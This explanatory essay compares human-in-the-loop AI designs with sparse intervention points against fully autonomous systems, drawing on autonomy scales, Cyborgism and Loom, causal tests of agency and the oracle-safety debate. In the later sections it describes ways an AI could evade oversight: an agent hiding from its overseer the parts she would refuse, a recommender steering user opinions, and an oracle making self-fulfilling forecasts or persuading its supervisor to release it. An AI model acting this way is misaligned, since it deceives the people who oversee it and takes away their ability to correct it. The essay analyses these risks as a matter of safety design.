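# Human-in-the-loop AI with sparse intervention points, compared with fully autonomous systems

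## What is a human-in-the-loop system with sparse intervention points?

Human-in-the-loop AI is AI whose operation includes a person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term broadly, for any system in which people give feedback, check outputs, make decisions or label data. They trace it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training.

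In the narrow sense, a system is human-in-the-loop if it cannot pass certain points without a person's response. This definition suits a comparison with autonomous systems better. Under it, a photo classifier that thousands of people helped to train but that now runs unattended has no human in the loop.

An intervention point is a moment when what the system does next depends on what a person says or does. An interval is the time the system works between two such points. Dense intervention means many points and short intervals, such as when someone edits a letter line by line with a chatbot. Sparse intervention means few points and long intervals. For example, a coding agent (an agent is a system that chooses its own actions over many steps to reach a goal) might work on a bug for three hours and stop once to ask permission to change the database. There is no agreed threshold between sparse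 and dense intervention.

Designers usually keep human intervention sparse for efficiency. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a design proposal for software agents, notes that continuous human involvement would cancel the efficiency gains of automation, while too little raises the risk of wrong or unsafe actions. It proposes tying each intervention to a specific event. The designer must then decide when the system calls on a person, who that person is, and what the exchange between them consists of.

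### What a person can do at an intervention point

A person can intervene by asking, choosing, approving or correcting. Asking means putting a question to the system and using the answer to decide what to do next. Choosing means picking an option or stating a preference, often in reply to a clarification question, in which the system asks what the person wants. Approving means saying yes or no to a proposed action, which waits at an approval gate until the person answers. Correcting means changing something the system has already planned or done.

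A single task can contain several intervention points. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user might buy museum tickets with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. She can edit the agent's plan so that it prefers the museums' own websites to resellers, and take over the browser if the agent struggles with a page. She must explicitly approve any payment before it is made, and she can check the final answer against a summary of the process. The designers fixed the payment approval in advance, whereas the takeover becomes an intervention point only when the user steps in.

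### Does the system wait?

Writers on autonomy, especially military autonomy, speak of humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. In most cases, the distinction depends on whether the work stops if the person does nothing. If it does, the person is in the loop. Otherwise, they are at most on the loop, meaning that they watch the work and may stop it.

The Washington Times (2024) describes air defence systems that keep a human in the loop and others that keep one on the loop. Israel's Iron Dome, an in-the-loop system, detects a rocket and predicts its path, and a human then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Some US Navy ships carry on-the-loop weapons, which can detect, track and fire on anti-ship missiles without human input, though a person can override them.

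In a fully autonomous system, no step waits for a person once somebody has set the goal. On-the-loop operation, in which a person watches and can stop the system, therefore counts as fully autonomous. So does a system that asks for approval but goes ahead if nobody answers within ten minutes, even if the request looks like an approval gate on the screen.

The test only works on a specific decision. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target after a pilot decides to launch it. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Some defence writers would abandon the vocabulary of loops altogether. An article in War on the Rocks objects that it falsely implies continuous human oversight. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense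 should stop evaluating AI in these terms, because what matters is how and to what extent people keep control of a process, wherever they stand in relation to a single decision. This criticism seems right about the label on its own, because "human in the loop" is an incomplete description unless it also specifies at which steps the system waits and what the person can change there.

### An invented example: 20 water mains out of 2,000

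Suppose a city has 2,000 water mains, the large pipes under its streets, and money to replace 20 this year. It has records of each pipe's age, material, soil and past breaks. Here are four hypothetical ways the engineer responsible for the programme could use AI.

An **oracle** is an AI that only answers questions. Over a week, the engineer asks it thirty questions, such as which cast-iron mains in the old town are most likely to break within five years and how many homes a given break would cut off. Each question is an intervention point, because the oracle does nothing until she asks the next one. The oracle supplies the probabilities. The engineer decides which mains to ask about and how to weigh a hospital without water against a flooded street, and she chooses the final 20 mains and decides on the contracts.

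A **decision-support tool** is an AI that supplies forecasts, rankings or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. In this case, it scores all 2,000 mains and returns a ranked list. The only intervention point is when she picks 20. She may take the top 20, or move the main outside a school up from place 31. She decides the final list and everything after it, but she doesn't decide what "risk" means unless she wrote the scoring formula. She is also unlikely to read as far as place 1,400, so in practice the ranking determines which mains nobody considers.

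The engineer states the goal. The agent estimates the risks, selects 20 mains, groups them into contracts and drafts the tenders, the documents that invite builders to bid. After two days of work, it stops at an approval gate, where she can sign the package, refuse it, or send it back with a correction. She still sets the goal and decides whether the package goes out, but she does not see the options the agent discarded unless she asks.

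An **autonomous system** given the same goal publishes the tenders, compares the bids, awards the contracts and schedules the road closures. The engineer sets the goal and the budget once, and there are no intervention points after the system starts. If she also has a live log and a stop button, she is "on the loop", but the system still does not wait for her.

Counting intervention points doesn't show what the engineer decides at each one. The ranking tool and the agent each have one built-in point, but she chooses the 20 herself when using the tool and approves or rejects the agent's 20.

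### Two ways of grading automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The waiting test falls between levels 5 and 6 of that scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting on it.

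A system can automate one part of a job completely and leave another part manual, so a single number cannot fully describe how automated it is. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore grade four functions separately, from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. They hold that automation replaces some of what people do, changes their work, and can place new demands on them. They would therefore judge a proposed design first by its effects on human performance, and then by criteria such as how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its decisions are.

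Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person instead and ask what role the user has. They distinguish five:

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request, or offers suggestions that it does not carry out without approval.
- **Collaborator (L2).** User and agent both plan and both work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
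- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and works over long stretches, and consults the user for preferences and expertise.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent contacts the user only about obstacles it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a sign-off.
- **Observer (L5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent ranks low on their autonomy scale if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks.

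The four versions of the water-main system come out as follows.

| Version | Gathering | Analysis | Selecting | Carrying out | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | partial | high | none | none | operator (L1) |
| Decision support | high | high | partial: it ranks, she picks | none | operator (L1) |
| Agent with signature | high | high | high, subject to her signature | partial: it drafts, publication waits | approver (L4) |
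| Autonomous system | full | full | full | full | observer (L5) |

Feng and colleagues wrote their user-role scale for agents, so L1 is only the nearest fit for an oracle or a ranking tool. It puts both at the same level, although the ranking tool does part of the selecting and the oracle does none. At higher levels, the scale makes finer distinctions than the grades on the four functions do. If the agent consulted the engineer about how to weigh hospitals before it chose the mains, it would move from L4 to L3, but its grades on the four functions would hardly change.

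Real products rarely stay at one level, so a level is best read as describing one way of using a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the user-role scale to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documentation without testing the products. Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3, and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business platforms were at L1 to L2 while an employee designed the agent, but often at L3 to L5 once the agent was running and an incoming email could trigger it. ChatGPT Agent's interface ranges from answering questions at L1 to taking actions on websites at L4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not foresee which request will trigger a real-world action.

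Sources differ on whether fully autonomous agents exist yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of autonomy taxonomies, repeats an earlier paper's statement that they are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's Comet browser L4 to L5 because it proceeds without pause once a user has entered a request. Both can be right, because "fully autonomous" has more than one definition. One scale in the review reserves its highest level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, and nothing on sale can do that. The waiting test looks at one task at a time, and by that test some consumer products are already fully autonomous.

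Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then allowing approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches a fixed success rate. The agent's level is the least user involvement it needs to reach that rate. But this procedure doesn't distinguish an agent that needs the user because its developers made it wait from one that is too weak to finish alone. This fits poorly with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate.

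### Frequency and importance

Intervention varies in frequency and importance. Frequency is the number of intervention points, where the system turns to a person, in a given amount of work. The importance of a point is how much the outcome would differ depending on the person's response.

For example, the agent might have one place left on the list and two of the city's mains to choose between. The main outside the hospital has a 2% chance of breaking this year, and the main under a residential street has an 8% chance. If a break at the hospital counts as twice as bad as an ordinary one, the hospital main scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the street main scores 8, so the street main gets the place. If it counts as ten times as bad, the hospital main scores 20 and gets the place instead. The engineer's answer to one clarification question about that weight decides this pair and perhaps many others among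 the 2,000. If the agent instead requested permission every time it opened a pipe's maintenance file, the engineer would face 2,000 intervention points, and a refusal at any one of them would at most spoil the estimate for a single pipe.

On the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, contact between user and agent is most frequent at L2, because an operator at L1 does much of the work herself, so frequency does not fall steadily as autonomy rises. Their example of an L4 agent includes an intervention point that is rare but of little importance. The agent, which is writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI, decides alone which datasets to download and analyse, but asks the user to confirm that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. They add that an L4 agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval carries risks similar to those of an L5 agent that earns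 it unaided. Even an approval step for an important decision can have almost no effect if the user always approves.

A count of interventions alone is misleading, because people who intervene about equally often can do very different shares of the work. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each carry out 20 web tasks with a browser agent, and logged who took every action. They measured frequency (interventions divided by total actions), intensity (human actions divided by agent actions), how late in the task the human actions came, and how often the person handed control back afterwards. They sorted the participants into four groups on these measures, and two of the groups intervened rarely. "Hands-off" users let the agent complete most tasks, while "takeover" users stepped in late and tended to keep control, often finishing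 the task themselves. The four styles describe these participants more than they form a general typology, since the sample was small and the clustering method needs the number of groups fixed beforehand, but the contrast between these two groups does not depend on the typology being general.

None of the four measures shows how important an intervention is, though. A click that changes the destination airport and a click that closes a pop-up each count as one human action. Mental effort isn't a reliable measure of importance either. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts interventions by the mental effort they require, and its lowest level includes holding back a single order in an automated warehouse until a storm has passed. That takes one easy decision about when to resume, but a great deal may depend on it if the order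 contains a hospital's medicines.

Removing one intervention point can therefore take away more of a user's control than removing most of the others. The engineer loses almost no control if the water-main agent stops requesting permission for each file. She loses most of it if the agent stops consulting her about the hospital, because whatever weight its developers left in the code then determines which streets the city digs up.

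## How can a few human choices steer a long stretch of machine reasoning?

The engineer's one answer about the hospital can shape two days of the water-main agent's work, although she does almost none of the reasoning. Kees and janus (2023) offer an explanation in *Cyborgism*, an essay that proposes a way to use language models in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay includes a short theory of what it means to steer a train of thought.

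### Thought as a path

Kees and janus describe thinking as a journey through a mental landscape, in which a mind makes many small moves on its way to a result. Each move follows from the machinery that produces it, so none is random, but only some come directly from what the mind wants. In their view, something is an agent if its preferences coordinate the journey by affecting the path at critical points. One nudge has little effect, but many in the same direction add up, and the thought ends somewhere the preferences favour.

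As someone plans a Saturday dinner, a recipe reminds her of a restaurant, then a holiday, then a friend she hasn't called. She isn't directing these thoughts. Then she remembers that she needs a menu, wonders whether the friend eats fish, and is back on the subject. Her wish to give a dinner guided two or three of perhaps fifty thoughts, and those made the rest useful.

In this account, a person could supply the preferences while a machine makes most of the moves.

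### Simulators, agents and cyborgs

Kees and janus are describing a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again. They call such a system a simulator because it predicts how something will develop and then moves it forward by drawing from the prediction.

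A simulator doesn't adjust its predictions to bring about a particular outcome. If a story about two sisters could end in a reconciliation or a lawsuit, the model assigns each a probability, and random sampling determines which one happens.

Simulators and agents also respond differently to disturbance. An agent's preferences pull it back on course, so its paths converge. A simulator's paths diverge, so a small change in the opening text can lead to a completely different document. Kees and janus compare prompting a simulator to rolling a ball over an uneven surface. The ball obeys physics throughout, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop. This makes a base model unreliable when it runs alone but easy to redirect when someone is watching. An agent is more reliable alone but harder to redirect, which helps only while it is heading where the person wants to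 go.

A cyborg, in their sense, is a human-in-the-loop system that combines human and artificial thought, with human preferences alone coordinating the thinking. They contrast it with a genie, an AI that takes an order and then works out and carries out everything else itself. They also think an oracle is more like an agent than it seems.

Describing a base model as a simulator does not establish that only the human steers. A base model may have no aims of its own, but it can continue a text about a character who does, and the text will then follow the character's aims. One commenter on *Cyborgism* similarly objected that steering also happens while the machine is generating text. Another wrote that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Kees and janus acknowledge this gap and list among the risks that people could build a system in which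 the human is not the source of agency, because nobody has properly formalised the intuitions about agency that the proposal depends on.

### Loom

Their main example of a tool for cyborgs is Loom, a writing interface that janus built for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The user writes an opening and asks for several continuations of a chosen length, which Loom shows as branches of a tree. She picks one and asks for continuations of that, or goes back to an earlier point and tries again. She prunes the other branches by not continuing them.

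Pruning steers the text even if the user never types another word. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the approach by Kees and two co-authors, explains that this happens because the model predicts each new piece from all the text before it, including its own earlier output. If the user keeps the branch in which the detective is tired and cynical, every later continuation starts from that detective. Her choice changes the probabilities of what follows without changing the model.

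In an appendix to the essay, janus describes using GPT-3 this way for about six months. At each step, janus generated a batch of continuations, usually fewer than five but sometimes around 100, and chose one. The next branching point was usually no more than a paragraph away. When janus wrote anything, it was often half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages. If a page holds four paragraphs, that branch contains roughly 1,200 choices.

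Even this much choosing left a lot to the model. janus could control any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once for a given amount of interaction. In one story, janus kept selecting branches that seemed relevant to how to write with a branching model. GPT-3 eventually produced an operating manual for an imaginary "Loom of Time", which described the kind of interface janus wanted and later built. janus had selected for a revelation of roughly that kind, but hadn't chosen the manual format.

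The evidence for this is mostly personal testimony, as Kees and janus say themselves. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had earlier built and tested a branching interface for writing fiction with GPT-3, but their insights also come from using it. janus also writes that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much directly with alignment research. The case for Loom is therefore good evidence that a person can steer long texts mainly by selecting, but it only weakly supports the claim that the results are better than what she would have written otherwise.

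### Fewer points, longer intervals

Loom is about as far from sparse intervention as a human-in-the-loop system can get. Kees and janus intend this, because their core proposal is to increase the bandwidth between a person and the model until the person can steer it like a part of their own thinking.

Short intervals take more of her time. Another commenter on the essay raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow component limits a whole process. If a share p of the work can run without the person, the whole can become at most 1 / (1 − p) times faster, however fast the machine is. With p = 50%, the limit is 2 times. With p = 90%, it's 10 times, and a hundredfold speed-up is possible only if the person does 1% of the work or less. *The Compleat Cybornaut* concedes that a person with a base model might be much less productive than an autonomous agent because the person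 becomes the bottleneck. Short intervals also use more computation in Loom, since each request sends the whole text to the model again.

The base models of 2023, which *Cyborgism* is about, could hardly work for longer intervals without human input. They lost track of long documents and drifted off task, so a person had to keep redirecting them. Developers now train models to act as agents that plan, use tools and keep working toward a goal for hours, which makes a two-day interval conceivable.

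Training a model further after the prediction stage changes the steering problem. Kees and janus noticed that models trained this way, such as ChatGPT, were more goal-directed than base models. They warned that everything such a model produces is filtered through preferences its users can't see. A person working with a current agent therefore influences its reasoning at a few points, while any preferences left by training can influence it at every step.

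### The arithmetic of choosing

The figures here and under the next heading are illustrations with invented inputs, not measurements of any real system.

Information theory measures a choice in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and a choice among eight is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ten choices among eight options give 30 bits and select one path out of 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

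The engineer's choices only partly determine which water mains end up on the list. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to pick 20 mains out of 2,000, so singling out one list takes about 158 bits of information. If she makes ten choices, each among eight options, she supplies at most 30 of those bits. The rest have to come from the pipe records, the goal she set and the agent's own reasoning. She can still get a list she is happy with, because a great many lists would satisfy her.

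A yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit of information, and less if the answer is predictable. If the engineer approves 95% of the packages she sees, each answer gives about 0.29 bits on average (−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05). If she always approves, her answers give none. A correction in her own words can give far more, since she can name an option the agent never offered.

Bits don't measure how good a choice is, since someone who rolls an eight-sided die ten times also selects one path in a billion. To see how much good choices help, suppose that option quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the person picks the option she thinks is best. The table gives the average quality of her pick, in standard deviations above the average option. A pick 1 standard deviation above the average is better than about 84% of all options.

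| Options | Bits | Gain if she judges perfectly | Gain if her ratings correlate 0.5 with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

Each added option helps less than the one before. Going from 8 options to 16 doubles the reading and improves the choice by 0.35 standard deviations. Better judgment helps more. The imperfect judge does worse with 16 options than the perfect judge does with 4.

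The timing of a reviewer's choices also matters. Suppose a report has ten parts whose quality varies independently, and the quality of the whole is their sum. If she reads eight complete drafts and picks the best, she gains 1.42 standard deviations on average. If she instead picks the best of eight versions of each part before the machine writes the next, she reads the same number of pages but gains 1.42 × √10, or about 4.5. She would need more than 100,000 complete drafts to match that. If she chooses only twice, once for each half of the report, she gains about 2.0.

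This is the best argument for dense steering, but it assumes that she can judge a part before seeing what follows from it, and often she can't. A promising first section can commit the report to an argument that fails in the sixth.

### The arithmetic of straying

The machine can go off course between intervention points. If each step has an independent 1% chance of straying, the machine stays on course through a 10-step interval about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and through a 100-step interval about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

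Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of error at each step, and a person checks its work at the end of each interval, always notices an error, and has the machine repeat the interval until it is right. A 100-step task then takes about 111 steps on average if she divides it into ten equal intervals, and about 273 if she checks only at the end. A lower error rate allows longer intervals. At 0.1% per step, the machine completes 100 steps without error 90% of the time, about as often as it completes 10 steps at 1%, so it can work about ten times as long between checks.

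In practice, errors aren't independent. Kees and janus point out that a base model predicts each piece of text from what came before, including its own mistakes, and a text with mistakes is likely to continue with more. How much this matters depends on the task. *The Compleat Cybornaut* distinguishes work that tolerates variation, such as fiction, from work that doesn't, such as a scientific paper. An odd turn in a story can pass for the author's intention, but one false claim in a paper can lead the model to write a bad one. An error can also be less final than the calculation assumes, because a coding agent that runs its own tests may find and fix the mistake before anyone looks.

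### When choices steer

A few choices can move the work toward what a person prefers only if the options include a good one. If 5% of the possible continuations are good, a batch of 8 contains at least one of them only 34% of the time, while a batch of 100 does so 99% of the time. The options also have to differ. Tuned models, which have had further training, often give nearly the same answer each time, a weakness researchers call mode collapse, and eight near-copies offer hardly any choice. One remedy in *The Compleat Cybornaut* is to have a base model generate many research directions or storylines, then pursue the most promising with a more reliable tuned model. A person who can write in her own option depends less on the ones the model generates.

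The engineer must also be able to tell the options apart. The less a user knows about a subject, the harder it is to spot an invented fact or think of the next question. Long intervals between choices make this harder because each option then condenses hours of work. If one of two pipe-replacement packages relies on an outdated soil map, the engineer may miss the error because she sees two equally tidy lists of 20 streets.

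A choice doesn't affect the outcome if every option leads to the same result. For example, the city digs up the same streets whether the tender documents list them alphabetically or by district. In Loom, where early text influences everything after it, some users ask for 5 to 10 continuations near the start and fewer than 3 a few levels further on. Early choices affect the outcome less reliably with an agent, because its paths tend to converge. An agent that strongly favours cheap contracts could offer the engineer three different plans on the first morning and select much the same 20 mains whichever plan the engineer chose.

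That last case also illustrates the most serious obstacle, which is something between intervention points that pulls the work toward another aim. Such a pull is worse than random error because it accumulates. Suppose each step moves the work one unit left or right at random. After 100 steps, the work will typically be about 10 units off course, since most of the moves cancel out. A steady pull of half a unit per step to the right would, by itself, move the work 50 units over the same 100 steps. If a person can correct about 10 units at each intervention point, she can handle the random errors by intervening every 100 steps, but to keep up with the pull she has to intervene every 20.

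Kees and janus's own theory explains why. Preferences, whether a person's or a machine's, get their power from many small nudges in one direction, and over a long interval the machine has far more chances to nudge than the person does. They add that this isn't an immediate problem while the machine's preferences agree with the person's, but the person can't easily check whether they agree, because the machine's preferences are deep inside a neural network.

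### A causal test of who is steering

A person may sign every document and influence none of them, so a log of who did what doesn't show who steered the work. A definition from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) can serve as a test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

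In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% if it heads left. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 10% and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese starts heading left. This change shows that the mouse chose its direction to get the cheese.

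A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues' method uses such experiments on every variable in a system to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

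The same reasoning applies to the water mains. Suppose the hospital installs its own water tank, so a break in the main outside no longer cuts off its supply. If the agent consults the engineer, she gives the hospital a lower weight and the list changes, so she is steering on that point. If the agent finds the tank in the city's records and lowers the weight itself, the agent is steering. If the weight is a fixed number in the code, the list doesn't change, and nobody in the running system is steering on that point.

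An approval gate can fail this test. If the engineer would sign the package whatever it did to the city, she isn't steering, because her decision doesn't respond to its consequences. She is still in the loop, since the work stops until she signs.

The test also shows how an agent can adapt to the person who is supposed to correct it. Kenton and colleagues analyse a model in which a human can override an agent's decisions, and find that the agent generally does worse if it ignores information about how the override works. Its decisions therefore come to depend on the override. This can be harmless, as when the engineer always refuses to close the market street and the agent stops proposing it. But the same dependence could lead an agent to describe a package in a way that hides the parts she would refuse.

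Another of their examples is a system that recommends content to a user. Earlier researchers had proposed training such a system on predicted clicks instead of actual ones, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the predictions come from. If they come from a model trained on past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to content changes the predictions, and through them what the system recommends. The system then influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way. With sparse intervention, someone therefore has to check both that the work responds to the person's choices and whether the system selects what it shows her for its effect on those choices.

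### Where the test gives no clear answer

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count reinforcement learning, a training process that rewards actions that lead to good results, as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. The fixed hospital weight is a similar case, since any steering happened when the developers chose the number. A current language-model agent is less clear-cut. Its weights are frozen too, but it can read in a file that a command now does something different and change its plan within the same session.

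The method can also fail when the person and the machine have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an assistance game, a model in which a human knows her own preferences and a robot with the same goal has to infer them from her actions. The method assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error that arises because the game breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it in later work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the human is in charge, because most designers are trying to build a perfectly cooperative assistant.

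Results also depend on the choice of variables. If a model of the water-main programme includes the number of mains replaced but leaves out what the engineer ultimately cares about, such as homes with running water, the method may identify the number of mains as her goal. The method's guarantee of a correct answer assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which a tired engineer won't always do. The experiments are also far easier to run in a software simulation than in a city.

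*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds the objection that the method can give opposite answers for two descriptions of essentially the same situation. The method finds an agent in the mouse example if the description includes separate variables for the rules governing the ice, the cheese and the mouse, but not if the description omits them. The paper also objects to the yes-or-no answer and proposes a continuous measure based on how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does. A graded measure fits sparse intervention better because the human and the machine usually share control. The engineer may largely determine how the city weighs its hospital against its flooded streets, while the agent largely determines which streets go into the same contract.

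## Is an AI that only answers questions safer than one that acts?

An agent can take its work in the wrong direction at any step between two intervention points. One remedy is to use an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, so that nothing happens until a person has read an answer and decided what to do with it.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. A tool is software that isn't an agent and has no goals of its own.

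In the water-main programme, a genie would replace 20 mains on the engineer's order and then wait. A sovereign tasked with keeping the city supplied would decide year after year which streets to dig up. A genie therefore has an intervention point after every command, as an oracle does after every answer, but a sovereign may have none.

An AI that only answers questions can easily become one that acts. A reader of *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Steve Byrnes, 2019) asked whether a voice assistant that reports the weather becomes an agent once it can also phone a hospital, and Byrnes replied that it does. By that standard, a chat assistant that can send emails is no longer an oracle, even if its user only asks it questions.

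### The debate over oracles and tools

An oracle has one channel to the world, so people can restrict and monitor it, and check an answer before anyone uses it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about advanced AI had overlooked tools. One of his examples was Google Maps, which works out and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Both an agent and a tool would calculate the best action, but the agent would carry it out, while the tool would show it to the user along with its likely results and the alternatives.

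Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, replied that limiting an AI to answering questions doesn't remove the main difficulty. A route planner has a simple measure of success, travel time, and the driver can see where the route goes. A program that plans how to cure a disease must search an enormous number of possible plans for a good one, so somebody still has to define "good", and no one can check every consequence of the plan it displays. Byrnes summarises the reply as saying that nobody knows how to make and operate a very capable oracle, or any other kind of advanced AI, safely.

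In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus make a different objection, that turning a base model into a good oracle means giving it abilities an agent also needs. A base model continues a text, and a correct answer is only one of many ways to continue a text that opens with a question. Developers have to make the model try to answer, follow a long argument without getting lost, keep track of current facts, and avoid mistakes. Kees and janus therefore see an oracle as much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. This is a good reason to think that research on oracles also brings agents closer, but it doesn't show that a finished oracle is as dangerous as an agent, and they leave that question open.

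Byrnes also defended oracles against Gwern Branwen's argument that people will build agents anyway because agents are more useful. He assumed that researchers would eventually make oracles safe, and argued that the world would then find it easier to agree to stop at oracles than at restrained agents. A rule that allows an advanced AI only to put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it, whereas a rule about how much impact an agent may have would be vague. A rogue employee could also remove an agent's habit of asking permission quite easily, but turning an oracle into an agent would take more work.

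Commenters criticized both the assumption and the rule. One wrote that making sure an oracle isn't secretly an agent seems as hard as the other problems of AI safety. Another expected a company close to the line to insist that its next upgrade was still permitted, especially if a delay would help a competitor. Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post has some errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

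### How an answer can act on the world

Suppose a regulator publishes an oracle's forecast of the chance that a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing.

The designers reward the oracle for accuracy, which they measure by squared error. They count a failure as 1 and survival as 0, subtract the forecast from the outcome, and square the difference. A forecast of 5% has an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, and a forecast of 95% has the same expected error, 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95². Every other forecast has a higher expected error, such as 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

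Both forecasts are accurate, because each comes true at the stated rate once the regulator publishes it. Rewarding accuracy therefore doesn't favor either one. Whether thousands of people lose access to their savings depends on something the designers didn't choose, such as an accident of training.

If a panic brings the bank down 99% of the time instead of 95%, a forecast of 99% has an expected squared error of only 0.0099. The reward then favours the forecast that ruins the bank, because a panic makes the bank's future easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

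A forecast can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If the oracle warns that the main outside the school will break and the engineer replaces it, the warning turns out to be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people want forecasts of risk to have this effect. But a reward for accuracy penalises the oracle for every warning that somebody acts on, and favours warnings about mains the engineer won't replace.

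An answer can also influence its reader directly. In informal role-playing games, one person has played a confined oracle and another its supervisor, and the oracle player has persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions these games but doesn't rely on them, since nobody knows how persuasive a future AI might be. The paper instead models a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give the answer that gets it released. The paper proposes two designs that are meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

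### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. In a small, random share of episodes, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasure events, a machine hides the answer from everyone. An automatic grader later compares the answer with the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other episodes, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before they read the answer.

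The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the machine erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, so its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Because the reward is zero whenever I is 0, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

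Under this rule, the best forecast in the bank case is the rate at which the bank would fail if the regulator published nothing. If that rate is 8%, a forecast of o has an expected squared error of (o − 0.08)² + 0.0736 in the erased episodes, which is lowest at o = 8%. A forecast of 95% has an expected error of about 0.83, because no customer sees it and no panic follows. If erasure happens only once in 100 episodes, the expected reward for every forecast shrinks by the same factor, so 8% is still the best forecast.

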